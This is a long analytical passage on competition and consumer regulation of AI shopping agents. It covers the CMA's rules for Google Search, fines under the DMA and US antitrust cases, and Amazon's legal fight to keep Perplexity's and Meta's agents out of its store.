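Several of the DMA's duties would suit AI agents. A gatekeeper must not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies, and it must rank on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory conditions. It must also give other companies free access to the features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own services use. The DMA's definition of ranking applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated", so an agent that recommends a single hotel is still ranking.

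These words have no effect on an agent until the Commission designates the agent or the service it belongs to. By July 2026, the Commission had not designated any AI service, as the French Autorité noted. The three-year condition also delays the presumption for new products. The Commission has made more use of the rules for services it has already designated. In January 2026, it opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features available to Gemini. It also began to consider whether suppliers of AI chatbots are entitled to some of Google's search data.

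The British system is more flexible because the CMA can write a rule for a product that legislators didn't foresee. But the CMA has to justify each rule separately, whereas a European gatekeeper has to follow the whole list of rules within six months of designation.

### Google Search is in, Gemini is out

The CMA designated Google in general search and search advertising on 10 October 2025. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK. The designation includes AI Overviews (summaries that appear with the search results) and AI Mode (a tab that answers questions with generative AI). The CMA wanted the designation to keep up as Google Search changed from a list of links into an "answer engine".

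The CMA left out the Gemini assistant, although Gemini uses Google's search results as one of many inputs and some people use it as a search engine. The CMA found the evidence mixed and considered the market for assistants small, new and fast-changing. Google Search received five to ten queries a day for every person in the UK, or roughly 10 to 20 billion a month. ChatGPT received one to two billion in June 2025, and many of those were not searches.

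The Knight Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google’s General Search Services* (2025) raised concerns about treating Gemini as a regular "user" of Google Search. Google owns both, so Gemini is not an ordinary customer. Publishers feared that Google's search products would threaten the future of independent media. In response, the CMA confirmed that the designation covers Google's "Top Stories", its News tab and its Discover feed, which together send publishers most of their visitors from Google. It left out the smaller Google News app.

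The boundary makes little sense to a consumer. The CMA's rules can apply to the answer when she asks AI Mode for a quiet hotel in York, but generally not when she asks Gemini the same question.

The CMA promised to keep Gemini under review and to consult the public before adding it to the designation. Even then, it has proposed to include only uses that amount to general search. Asking Gemini for a list of hotels would probably qualify, but telling it to book one might not. *Key takeaways from the CMA's first round of SMS designations*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes a broader option, in which the CMA opens a further investigation and extends the designation to a similar or connected activity.

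### What Google has to do

The CMA imposed its first conduct requirement on 3 June 2026 to protect publishers. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let any website withhold its content from Google's generative AI while remaining in ordinary search. The controls cover training, fine-tuning and grounding (looking up content to answer a particular question). Google must not rank a website lower for using them. It must also explain how it uses publishers' content, give them data on how people engage with it in AI answers, and take reasonable steps to attribute it "clearly and accurately".

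This requirement lets publishers stop Google from using content it collected for search in products such as Gemini, even though the assistant is outside the designation. The CMA can therefore sometimes regulate what a company does outside the designated activity, if the connection to that activity is strong enough.

Many publishers wanted more. Some asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because the Overviews are so prominent that publishers might feel they have to appear in them. The CMA was not convinced by the case for more detailed controls. But after the CMA published its proposal in January, Google announced that it was developing an opt-out, so the prospect of a rule may have had some effect months before the rule itself.

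The duty to attribute content is the most useful part for people who use agents. In the French tests, ChatGPT consulted Reddit for hundreds of answers but almost never cited it. Google must now make the sources for its AI search features clearer, but a list of sources doesn't show whether a commission influenced the choice.

On 17 June, the CMA imposed two more requirements. One concerns data portability and lets people transfer their search data to other companies' services. The other concerns fair ranking and is the closest the CMA has come to a rule against steering. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google has four main duties:

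- It must rank and present unpaid results, including those in AI features, by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria". It must ignore whether a website advertises with Google or has "entered into other commercial or contractual arrangements with Google".
- It must "apply the same, objective criteria" to its own products and to equivalent products from other companies.
- It must explain publicly how it ranks results and give websites 15 or 30 business days' notice of important changes.
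- It must give websites a way to complain about the effects of those changes, and about penalties its staff impose manually.

Google can suspend the second duty for up to six months while it introduces a new feature, but only as far as it needs to find out how useful the feature is. Google also asked for this exemption when it improves existing features, but the CMA refused to make it automatic in those cases, so Google has to apply for approval.

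### The ranking rule and the York hotel

Google announced in May 2026 that it would build AI agents into Search. The CMA says the fair ranking requirement will apply as Google adds more generative AI to its general search services. Suppose an agent in AI Mode recommends only the Crown, which pays Google a higher commission than the Bell.

Some of the rule's wording fits this case well. A "publisher" is anyone who makes content available on the web, so both hotels count if they have websites. A commission is a commercial arrangement, and Google must not take it into account in unpaid results. The CMA would not have to show that the average consumer would have chosen differently, and Google could not defend itself by pointing to a disclosure in its terms. The notice doesn't define "ranking", but an agent that picks one hotel out of fifty has presumably ranked them.

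The duty also covers how Google presents results. In the bookshop experiment, chatbots sold sponsored books partly by describing the others flatly. This kind of persuasion is hard to address under consumer law. But if Google's agent praised hotels that advertise and gave the rest a dull sentence each, the CMA could argue that Google was presenting the hotels in a discriminatory way, even if every statement was true.

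Other parts of the wording are harder to apply to agents, starting with the exclusion of "paid-for search results, features or content". If Google labels the Crown as sponsored, the ranking rule no longer applies. Several companies asked the CMA to include paid results, and a few warned that paid and unpaid results were becoming harder to tell apart, but the CMA kept the exclusion. A user can scroll past an advertisement on an ordinary results page, but if an agent makes only one recommendation, that recommendation may be an advertisement. It is also unclear whether a result is "paid-for" if the hotel pays nothing for its place but owes a commission once the guest books.

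The requirement covers results "shown to" people in the UK. If a user tells the agent to book anything suitable under £220, it may do so without showing her any results. Google could then argue that the requirement doesn't apply, and the user would have no list to compare with the agent's choice.

The duty to give notice depends partly on how well Google understands its own system. Google must announce a change if websites can respond to it. It must also announce a change that could significantly shift rankings, but only if the change is one "which Google can explain". Engineers can usually explain a new policy against spam. But if an updated model starts ranking large hotels higher and nobody at Google knows why, Google may not have to warn small hotels.

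The complaints process has a similar weakness. Google must report feedback to the CMA if at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days. A hotel can see that it has fallen from second to ninth on a results page, but it cannot see that an agent passed it over in thousands of private conversations. The process is also open only to publishers, so the guest at the Crown could not use it.

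An agent could comply fully with the rule and still serve its user badly, because the rule only requires fairness between sellers. If every hotel paid Google 5% of the room price, Google would earn more from expensive rooms, but an agent that favoured those rooms would not be discriminating between hotels on the basis of their contracts. The CMA could reply that it expects Google to reward relevance and quality, and that a higher price improves neither. But the rule only calls for "objective" criteria, and the CMA declined requests to define the word.

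The CMA could close several of these gaps by amending the requirement. A version for agents could cover every option the agent considers, whether or not the user sees it, and every payment that depends on what the user buys. The CMA would have to consult again and show that the change was proportionate, but it would not need a new Act of Parliament.

### Checking that Google complies

The ranking rule takes effect only on 17 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. The CMA originally proposed that an independent auditor examine Google's ranking systems at the start. Publishers and travel companies such as Skyscanner and Trainline supported this, but Google called it unnecessary and offered to audit itself under the CMA's supervision. The CMA dropped the independent audit and required Google to produce a plan explaining its internal policies, how it will monitor them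 and who will be responsible.

Google must also report on its compliance every six months in the first year, and annually after that if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA will receive detailed figures and expects Google to publish a summary. If the CMA has doubts, it can demand more information, commission an expert report or open an investigation.

This was reasonable for ordinary search, where thousands of websites watch their own rankings and quickly notice changes. It would be riskier for agents because outsiders see little of what they do, so the CMA would probably need to use its power to order tests early.

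### Phones and office software

The CMA also designated Apple and Google in mobile platforms in October 2025. In February 2026, it obtained commitments from both companies instead of imposing conduct requirements. They promised to review and rank apps in their stores fairly, objectively and transparently, and not to unfairly use the data they collect when reviewing other companies' apps. Apple also promised a clearer process for developers who want access to features of the iPhone's operating system. The CMA can still impose requirements if the companies do not keep these promises.

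The commitments could help a small company get its agent into an app store or connect it to more of the phone's features. They do not cover how an installed agent treats its user.

Microsoft may be next. The CMA opened an investigation into its business software in May 2026. SCL's *CMA launches strategic market status investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) notes that familiar workplace tools were moving towards agentic AI at the time. According to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026), the CMA has proposed to designate Microsoft in five activities, including its PC operating system and productivity software suite. Later measures may cover AI features in productivity tools, which could affect Copilot.

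The CMA's main concern is what Microsoft charges businesses to run its software on other companies' clouds, so a rule on whose interests Copilot serves is unlikely to be its first. Microsoft opposes the designation and says commercial success is not evidence of entrenched power. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

### The agents that escape

A conduct requirement applies to a designated company in a designated activity, so the same behaviour can be forbidden in one agent and allowed in another.

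| Agent | Covered by the UK's ranking rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in Google's AI Mode | Probably, for unpaid results | Part of the search designation |
| Gemini | No | Left out, but under review |
| Copilot | No | The CMA has not yet decided on Microsoft |
| Muse | No | No designation for Meta |
| Dots | No | No designation for OpenAI |
| A start-up's agent | No | The company is too small to designate |

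Meta easily exceeds the turnover threshold, but the CMA would find it very hard to show that a product as new as Muse has entrenched market power. The CMA could try to designate Meta in messaging instead, since people can talk to Muse in WhatsApp. That might support a rule on how WhatsApp treats rival agents, but a rule on which products Muse buys would be much harder to connect to messaging.

OpenAI has far more users but less revenue. It took in about $13 billion worldwide in 2025, well below the £25 billion threshold, but it is growing fast enough that it may soon be eligible. The CMA would then have to show that OpenAI's market power is likely to last, even though ChatGPT's share of users has been falling. A start-up could take secret commissions from every hotel in York and still be far below the thresholds.

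There are good reasons for this gap. Users can leave a small company's agent if it serves them badly, and detailed rules could cost the company more than they would save its users. Consumer law also still applies to the company. But users rarely notice a secret commission, whatever the size of the company taking it. Designation depends on a supplier's market power, but even a supplier without that power can steer users who trust its agent and delegate heavily to it.

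The CMA may be able to influence smaller suppliers through the rules it writes for Google. In September 2026, it proposed that Google offer people a choice of search services when they first use an Android phone or the Chrome browser, and prompt them to choose again every year. The list would include qualifying AI assistants, but only if they fairly attribute publishers' content (CMA, 2026). If the proposal goes ahead, ChatGPT would have to meet this condition to appear on the list, even though the CMA has not designated OpenAI. The CMA could in principle add a condition about disclosing commissions, if it could show that this was proportionate.

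Google is contesting the inclusion of AI assistants. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants more assistants to be eligible, while the search company DuckDuckGo fears that the method of allocating places would favour large AI apps. Wraight (2026) reports in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* that the CMA was still considering the responses in early November and expects to decide by the end of the year. A supplier that didn't want a place on the list could ignore the conditions.

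Designation is also slow. The CMA opened its investigation of Google Search in January 2025, and the ranking rule takes effect 23 months later. If the CMA opened an investigation of a personal AI agent in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, the first such rule would take effect in November 2028. By then the agent might have enough entrenched power to justify the designation, and its users might have spent two years buying what it recommended.

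## Do fines and court orders change what platforms do?

A supplier that breaks the law can face a fine or a court order even if no conduct requirement covers it. Agencies in the EU, the US and the UK have punished large platforms this way for years. The platforms have usually changed their products in response, but often late and by less than the agencies wanted.

### Fourteen years of Google Shopping

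In February 2010, several companies complained to the European Commission that Google was pushing their websites down its search results. The Commission opened a formal investigation that November, as Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn recount in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing* (2026). In June 2017, it fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that Google showed its own comparison shopping service in boxes with pictures at the top of the page, while rival services appeared as plain blue links that Google's algorithms could demote. Google appealed twice and lost its final appeal in September 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024).

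The court held that a dominant company does not necessarily break the law by self-preferencing, or treating its own products better than its rivals', but that Google broke the law in the circumstances of this market. An agency that wanted to use the precedent against a dominant platform's AI agent would have to examine the circumstances of that case.

The Commission ordered Google to treat rivals equally but let Google decide how. Google let rival comparison services bid for places in the shopping boxes. Their share of those places rose from 1% or 2% in January 2018 to as much as 32% that autumn, according to Search Engine Land's *Google PLA antitrust remedy turning comparison engines into agencies*. But Competition Policy International's *EU Rivals Accuse Google Shopping Of Not Playing Fair* reports that, in a 2020 study of 10.5 billion clicks, less than 1% of the traffic through Google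 Shopping reached the rivals' own sites. That study was not neutral, since 25 comparison services commissioned it. Both figures may still be right, because rivals typically bought places for shops' advertisements, and clicks on those went straight to the shops.

Hyman and colleagues compared Google's results pages in three European countries with American ones. The 2017 order and the later rules in the DMA had clearly changed the layout and labels in Europe. In an online simulation, these changes led people to click on rivals' links somewhat more often, though the effect depended partly on how strong the rival's brand was. Remedies Google proposed before 2017 had at most a modest effect, which other changes to the page could erase. Fairsearch, a group of Google's competitors, paid for part of the research.

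### Faster fines under the DMA

Legislators later put a ban on self-preferencing into the DMA (Tech Policy Press, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*). In July 2026, nine years after the Shopping decision, the Commission found that Google was still favouring its own services, including shopping and hotels. It fined the company €460 million for this and another €430 million for restricting how app developers tell users about cheaper offers outside its Play store (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The search decision covers nine services, including a solitaire game (PPC Land, *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*).

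The DMA case took 28 months from the opening of the investigation to the fine, compared with 79 months for Google Shopping. The Commission saved time partly because it did not have to prove harm to competition. Google had begun testing changes to how it displays hotels and flights, and had proposed ways to apply the decision to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Commission is still discussing those proposals with it.

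Before Google, only Apple and Meta had been fined under the DMA (Axios, *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine*, 2026). In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from directing users to cheaper offers, and Meta €200 million for making people choose between paying for a subscription and accepting personalised advertising. Both companies appealed, but they also changed their products. Apple revised its rules and fees two months later, though it kept charging commission on some purchases outside its store. In December 2025, Meta agreed to offer Europeans a version with less personalised advertising. Each fine equalled about half a day of the company's revenue, so the threat of daily penalties for continued non-compliance probably influenced them more.

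### Google and Meta in American courts

The US Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over the contracts that made it the default search engine on most phones and browsers. Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for these contracts by 2021. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, and he issued a final judgment on 5 December 2025. It lasts six years, according to Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) describes what Google has to do:

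- It must not make exclusive deals for its search engine or its generative AI products. It may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year.
- It must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index data, and share some data on what users search for and click on.
- It must supply competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use Google's results for up to 40% of its queries, and the share then falls.

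AI companies can also get the data and search results if they plan to compete in search. Mehta wanted to stop Google from protecting Gemini with the same tactics it had used to protect its search engine. This could help a rival assistant get onto a phone, but it doesn't stop any assistant from steering its users.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He also rejected a complete ban on payments for default placement, although he acknowledged that phone makers would tend to stay with Google because it could pay the most. He feared that a ban would hurt the phone makers and their customers, and he thought AI companies now had enough money to compete. He offered to reconsider if competition did not recover.

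In September 2026, another judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to break up Google's advertising technology business and ordered changes to its conduct instead. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges found serious violations but left Google with the means to repeat them. He works for the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in both cases.

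Neither side has accepted the search judgment. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole verdict, while the government wants a ban on payments but no longer seeks the sale of Chrome. They have jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also disagree about how to carry out the existing remedies (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). The final remedy is still uncertain six years after the lawsuit began.

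The FTC's case against Meta shows that a regulator can also lose because of delay. The FTC sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, arguing that Meta had a monopoly in social networking among friends and family. By the time Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025, friends' posts took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok. Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a current monopoly, and that the FTC had failed to do so. The FTC has appealed.

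### Did choice screens change what people use?

A choice screen asks people to pick a browser or search engine instead of giving them the device's default. Microsoft introduced one in Europe in 2010 to settle a case with the European Commission. Competition specialists assumed for more than a decade that it had worked, according to *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026). The Commission did not monitor it closely. Microsoft left the screen out of a Windows update in 2011, and about 15 million users did not see it over the next 14 months. The Commission later fined Microsoft €561 million for the omission.

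Choice screens have barely reduced Google's share in Europe. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that changes to defaults cut Google's share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area, but by more than ten in Russia and Turkey. The number of users each measure reached helps explain the difference. The DMA's newer choice screens reduced the shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%, according to research cited in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026).

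A small competitor can still gain a lot from choice screens. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries, before and after the DMA required choice screens in March 2024. From the fifteenth month on, Firefox had 113% more daily users on iPhones than it would otherwise have had, but only 12% more on Android phones. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Google mostly showed it on new phones. The data came from Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which employs two of the researchers, and did not cover other browsers. Firefox also started from a small base, so it could double its use on iPhones without much effect on the market leaders.

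The best evidence on why people stay with Google comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Microsoft's Bing. When they offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those kept it when they could choose freely afterwards. Most of those who kept it said Bing was better than they had expected.

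Allcott and colleagues then used a model to compare remedies. A choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year because many people strongly prefer Google. If browsers started with Bing and offered a choice later, Google would lose 15 points and users would be about as well off. Giving Bing Google's data, which resembles part of Mehta's remedy, would make little difference. The researchers consider that last estimate more speculative, and it does not cover an AI company that starts with much less data than Bing.

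People can also work around a remedy. The DMA led Google to stop linking directly to Google Maps from the maps in its European search results, which made Google Maps harder to reach but gave people no reason to try another service. Pape and Rossi's *Is Competition Only One Click Away?* found that searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" then rose by more than 21% in the EU, and found little sign that rival map services gained traffic.

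### Amazon Prime and the limits on the FTC

Consumer cases can get people refunds. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 for signing people up to its Prime subscription without proper consent and making it hard to cancel. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, many of whom could get up to $51 without filing a claim. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, but it also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easier way to cancel.

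The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule would have required companies across the economy to make cancelling a subscription as simple as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to apply, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the costs and alternatives. The court did not find the rule itself unreasonable. A similar mistake could undo an FTC rule on AI agents after years of work.

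The FTC could obtain so much from Amazon because the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which covers online subscriptions, allows fines and refunds. Its power to obtain money is much weaker in ordinary cases. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had long used to get refunds in federal court only lets judges stop illegal conduct. The FTC had returned $11.2 billion to consumers in the five years before the ruling, much of it under that provision.

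If the agent in the York example took a secret commission from an American user, the FTC could ask a judge to stop the practice but generally could not fine the supplier for a first offence under Section 5. To get refunds without a settlement, it would usually have to win an internal case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The subscription law would help if the supplier had tricked people into paying for the agent, but not if the agent simply chose the wrong hotel.

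The FTC has also lost its independence from the president. Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss its commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without giving such a reason, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. A district court ordered her reinstatement, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court. On 29 June 2026, the court ruled 6–3 that the restriction on dismissals was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The majority reasoned that an agency that makes binding rules and sues companies exercises executive power, which the president must control.

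A president could use this control to push the FTC to act against AI agents, or to protect a supplier he favours. The agency's policy may therefore change more sharply after elections. Congress could still require votes from both parties before the FTC acts, but that would slow the agency and might sometimes stop it from acting.

### The CMA's first 18 months

According to Cochrane, the CMA had settled seven of its 20 investigations by October 2026, 18 months after it gained direct enforcement powers. In the six months from April 2026, the CMA imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress.

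These sums are tiny compared with the Amazon settlement, but the CMA has been quick. In November 2025, it opened eight cases about online pricing practices, such as adding fees late in a purchase, and settled seven of them in less than a year. The companies included the furniture retailer Wayfair and the gym chain Gold's Gym. Such cases are relatively simple because investigators can take a screenshot of the price. The CMA has not yet used these powers against an agent for steering, so it is unclear whether it could work as fast when the evidence is in logs and system prompts.

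### When breaking the law pays

Suppose that a fine can't exceed 10% of a company's annual turnover, T, and that the company has a one-in-five chance of being caught and fined. The expected fine is at most:

0.2 × 0.10T = 0.02T

This is 2% of turnover. Illegal conduct that earns more than that is profitable on average, even if the agency always imposes the maximum fine.

A start-up with a turnover of £5 million might have a hotel agent that earns an extra £200,000 by steering 20,000 bookings. The maximum fine is £500,000, so with a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine is £100,000. If the CMA would also order £200,000 in refunds, the expected cost rises to £140,000, and steering is still profitable. The chance of being caught would have to exceed about 29% (200,000 ÷ 700,000) for steering to lose money on average.

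Delay makes the problem worse. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine in seven years costs it about half as much in today's terms:

0.02T ÷ 1.1⁷ ≈ 0.0103T

The company also keeps earning money from the conduct in the meantime. An income of £1 a year for seven years is worth about £4.87 today, so the conduct is profitable if it earns the company more than 0.0103T ÷ 4.87 a year, or about 0.21% of turnover. This assumes constant turnover. If turnover grows, the maximum fine grows too, which offsets some of the effect of the delay.

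Actual penalties have been well below 10%.

| Case | Time from formal opening or lawsuit to penalty | Amount | Approximate share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping (2017) | 79 months | €2.42 billion | 3% |
| Apple, DMA (2025) | 13 months | €500 million | 0.1% |
| Meta, DMA (2025) | 13 months | €200 million | 0.1% |
| Amazon Prime (2025) | 27 months | $2.5 billion, including refunds | 0.4% |
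| Google, DMA (2026) | 28 months | €890 million | 0.25% |

The one-in-five chance is only an assumption. Regulators watch Google closely, so it is more likely to be caught, whereas they might never discover a start-up's secret commission. The calculation also leaves out legal costs and harm to reputation, which companies worry about too. Still, doubling the chance of detection raises the expected fine as much as doubling the fine. For AI agents, regular tests and access to logs may therefore deter more steering than a higher maximum fine.

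### The case for punishment

Defenders of these cases can point out that the Shopping decision established a principle that legislators turned into a general rule for gatekeepers, and that it helped Google's competitors claim compensation. In November 2025, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €465 million to Idealo and €107 million to another price-comparison company, although Google said it would appeal. A company that expects such claims has to expect to pay more than the fine alone.

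Fines may also prevent violations that nobody hears about, because a company's lawyers advise against a plan before it starts. In a 2007 survey for the Office of Fair Trading, one of the CMA's predecessors, competition lawyers estimated that companies had abandoned or changed about four possible abuses of dominance for each one the agency acted on. Lawyers may overestimate the value of their own advice, and nobody can count these plans directly. Still, judging enforcement only by what companies do after they are found to have broken the law would miss this benefit.

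Deterrence depends on companies knowing what is illegal. Amazon's settlement is a fairly clear warning to other subscription businesses about hidden cancel buttons. No fine or judgment has yet established when a commission makes an agent's recommendation unlawful, so one well-chosen case could influence many suppliers even if the penalty were small.

### Punishing a product that changes every month

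If a supplier updated its agent every month, it would release 79 versions before the fine in a case as long as Google Shopping. The version that steered users might no longer exist when investigators asked to test it. Evidence can disappear even when the product doesn't change. According to the Justice Department's brief, Google systematically destroyed employees' internal messages, including for several years after it was told to preserve evidence. A regulator investigating an agent would need to order the supplier at the start of the case to keep old models, system prompts and logs.

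An order also has to keep working after a product is redesigned. A rule about boxes at the top of a results page is of little use once a chat replaces the page. An order for an agent could instead specify an outcome, for example that switching a commission on must not change how often the agent picks a hotel by more than two percentage points. The supplier would have to test each major version and keep the results. At about 6,500 runs with the commission on and the same number with it off, testing would cost a large supplier very little.

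Consumer law cases suit fast-changing products like AI agents better than monopoly cases do. An agency can act against a misleading promise without proving that the supplier is dominant, so it doesn't risk losing because the market changed during the trial, which is how the FTC lost to Meta. The CMA's pricing cases suggest it can finish simple cases within a year, although an agent might change 12 times in that time.

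A supplier can refund purchases made through an old version of an agent, even if the agent has since changed. But the agency has to work out how much each person lost. In the Prime case, it could start from the subscription fee. The guest in York paid £200 for the Crown and would have paid the same for the Bell, so she missed out on a quieter room but lost no money.

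## Can competition between agents protect their users?

A guest who suspects that her agent booked the Crown for the commission can switch to another agent without waiting for a regulator. If enough users did so, suppliers would lose more from departing customers than they earned in commissions from steering, and they would compete to be loyal to users. Perplexity's decision to drop advertising suggests that some suppliers already see trust as a selling point. On this view, competition agencies should keep the market for agents open and leave the rest to users.

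### When users can't judge what they bought

Competition works well for qualities that users can see. A user notices if her agent is slow, books the wrong date or costs twice as much as another, so suppliers have good reasons to avoid all three. She is much less likely to notice disloyalty. The guest at the Crown, for example, may have had a pleasant stay, and she never saw the Bell to compare it with.

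Economists call a service a credence good if customers can't judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repairs are a typical example, because a driver whose car works again still doesn't know whether the new part was necessary. Much of an agent's advice is similarly hard to judge.

Competition alone may not make sellers honest when only they know how much of a service each buyer needs. Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter studied this kind of market in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for providing too little. Letting sellers build a reputation had little effect.

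An example shows how a disloyal agent could win customers from a loyal one. Suppose a user has her agent make 60 purchases a year. One agent is free but takes commissions from sellers, and its steering costs her an average of £2 per purchase in higher prices or worse products. A neutral agent takes nothing from sellers and charges her £5 a month.

| Yearly cost to the user | Free agent | Neutral agent |
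|---|---|---|
| Subscription | £0 | £60 |
| Loss from steering | £120 | £0 |
| Total | £120 | £60 |

The neutral agent would save her £60 a year, but the subscription is the only cost she sees. She will choose the free agent unless she believes that steering costs her more than £1 per purchase. Competition between free agents may not help her either. If one supplier halves its steering, each user gains £60 a year without noticing, while the supplier gives up commissions that its competitors can spend on a better app. (Someone who makes fewer than 30 purchases a year is better off with the free agent, even with the steering.)

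If the neutral supplier warns people about steering, a user who believes the warning can avoid paying for a subscription by keeping the free agent and asking it for a neutral comparison table before each purchase. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, asking for such a table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson described this problem in 2006: a company that teaches customers about hidden costs may only help them get more out of its rival's product.

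Competition between agents protects users better when they buy standard products. A user can ask a second agent for the price of a particular kettle and see whether the first one overpaid. If two agents recommend different hotels, the user can't easily tell which recommendation is better, because the agents may have weighed features such as breakfast differently.

### May a shop block its customers' agents?

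Even a loyal agent is of limited use if the largest shops block it. The main legal test so far is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things at the user's request.

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (a label that browsers send to websites) that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Courthouse News reported Amazon's complaint that the agent posed as a human customer using Google Chrome.

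Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if it had the user's. The judge relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In that case, a company kept entering Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

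The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under either hacking law, because the user herself was accessing Amazon, through her own computer. The opinion called the agent "a tool, not a person", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. They wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity out, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026).

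The ruling does not give agents a right to access online shops. It leaves open whether Perplexity is liable under other laws, and a footnote confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The law professor Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, asks whether Amazon could now take legal action against the users instead.

Amazon began relying on those terms within weeks. It started blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Muse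 might also be more vulnerable than Comet under hacking law, because it runs in the cloud and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on users reaching Amazon through their own computers.

Amazon has some good arguments for blocking agents. It says criminals could hijack Comet's agent to get at customers' private data, and prompt injection makes this a realistic danger. It also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, although Meta replies that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Shops detect fraud partly by looking for customers who behave like software. If shops have to admit agents that don't identify themselves, they will find it harder to stop thieves who test stolen cards or resellers who buy up scarce products. Shops may also have to pay for returns when an agent orders the wrong thing.

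But Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to suppress a product that threatens its income from advertising and upselling. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested "Buy For Me", a feature that buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. If Amazon kept every other agent out, its customers could not choose between agents in the shop they use most, though they could elsewhere.

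Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's cooperation. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app runs its own business with the restaurant. Muse uses the customer's account to buy what she could have bought herself, so it is more like a friend she sends to collect her dinner.

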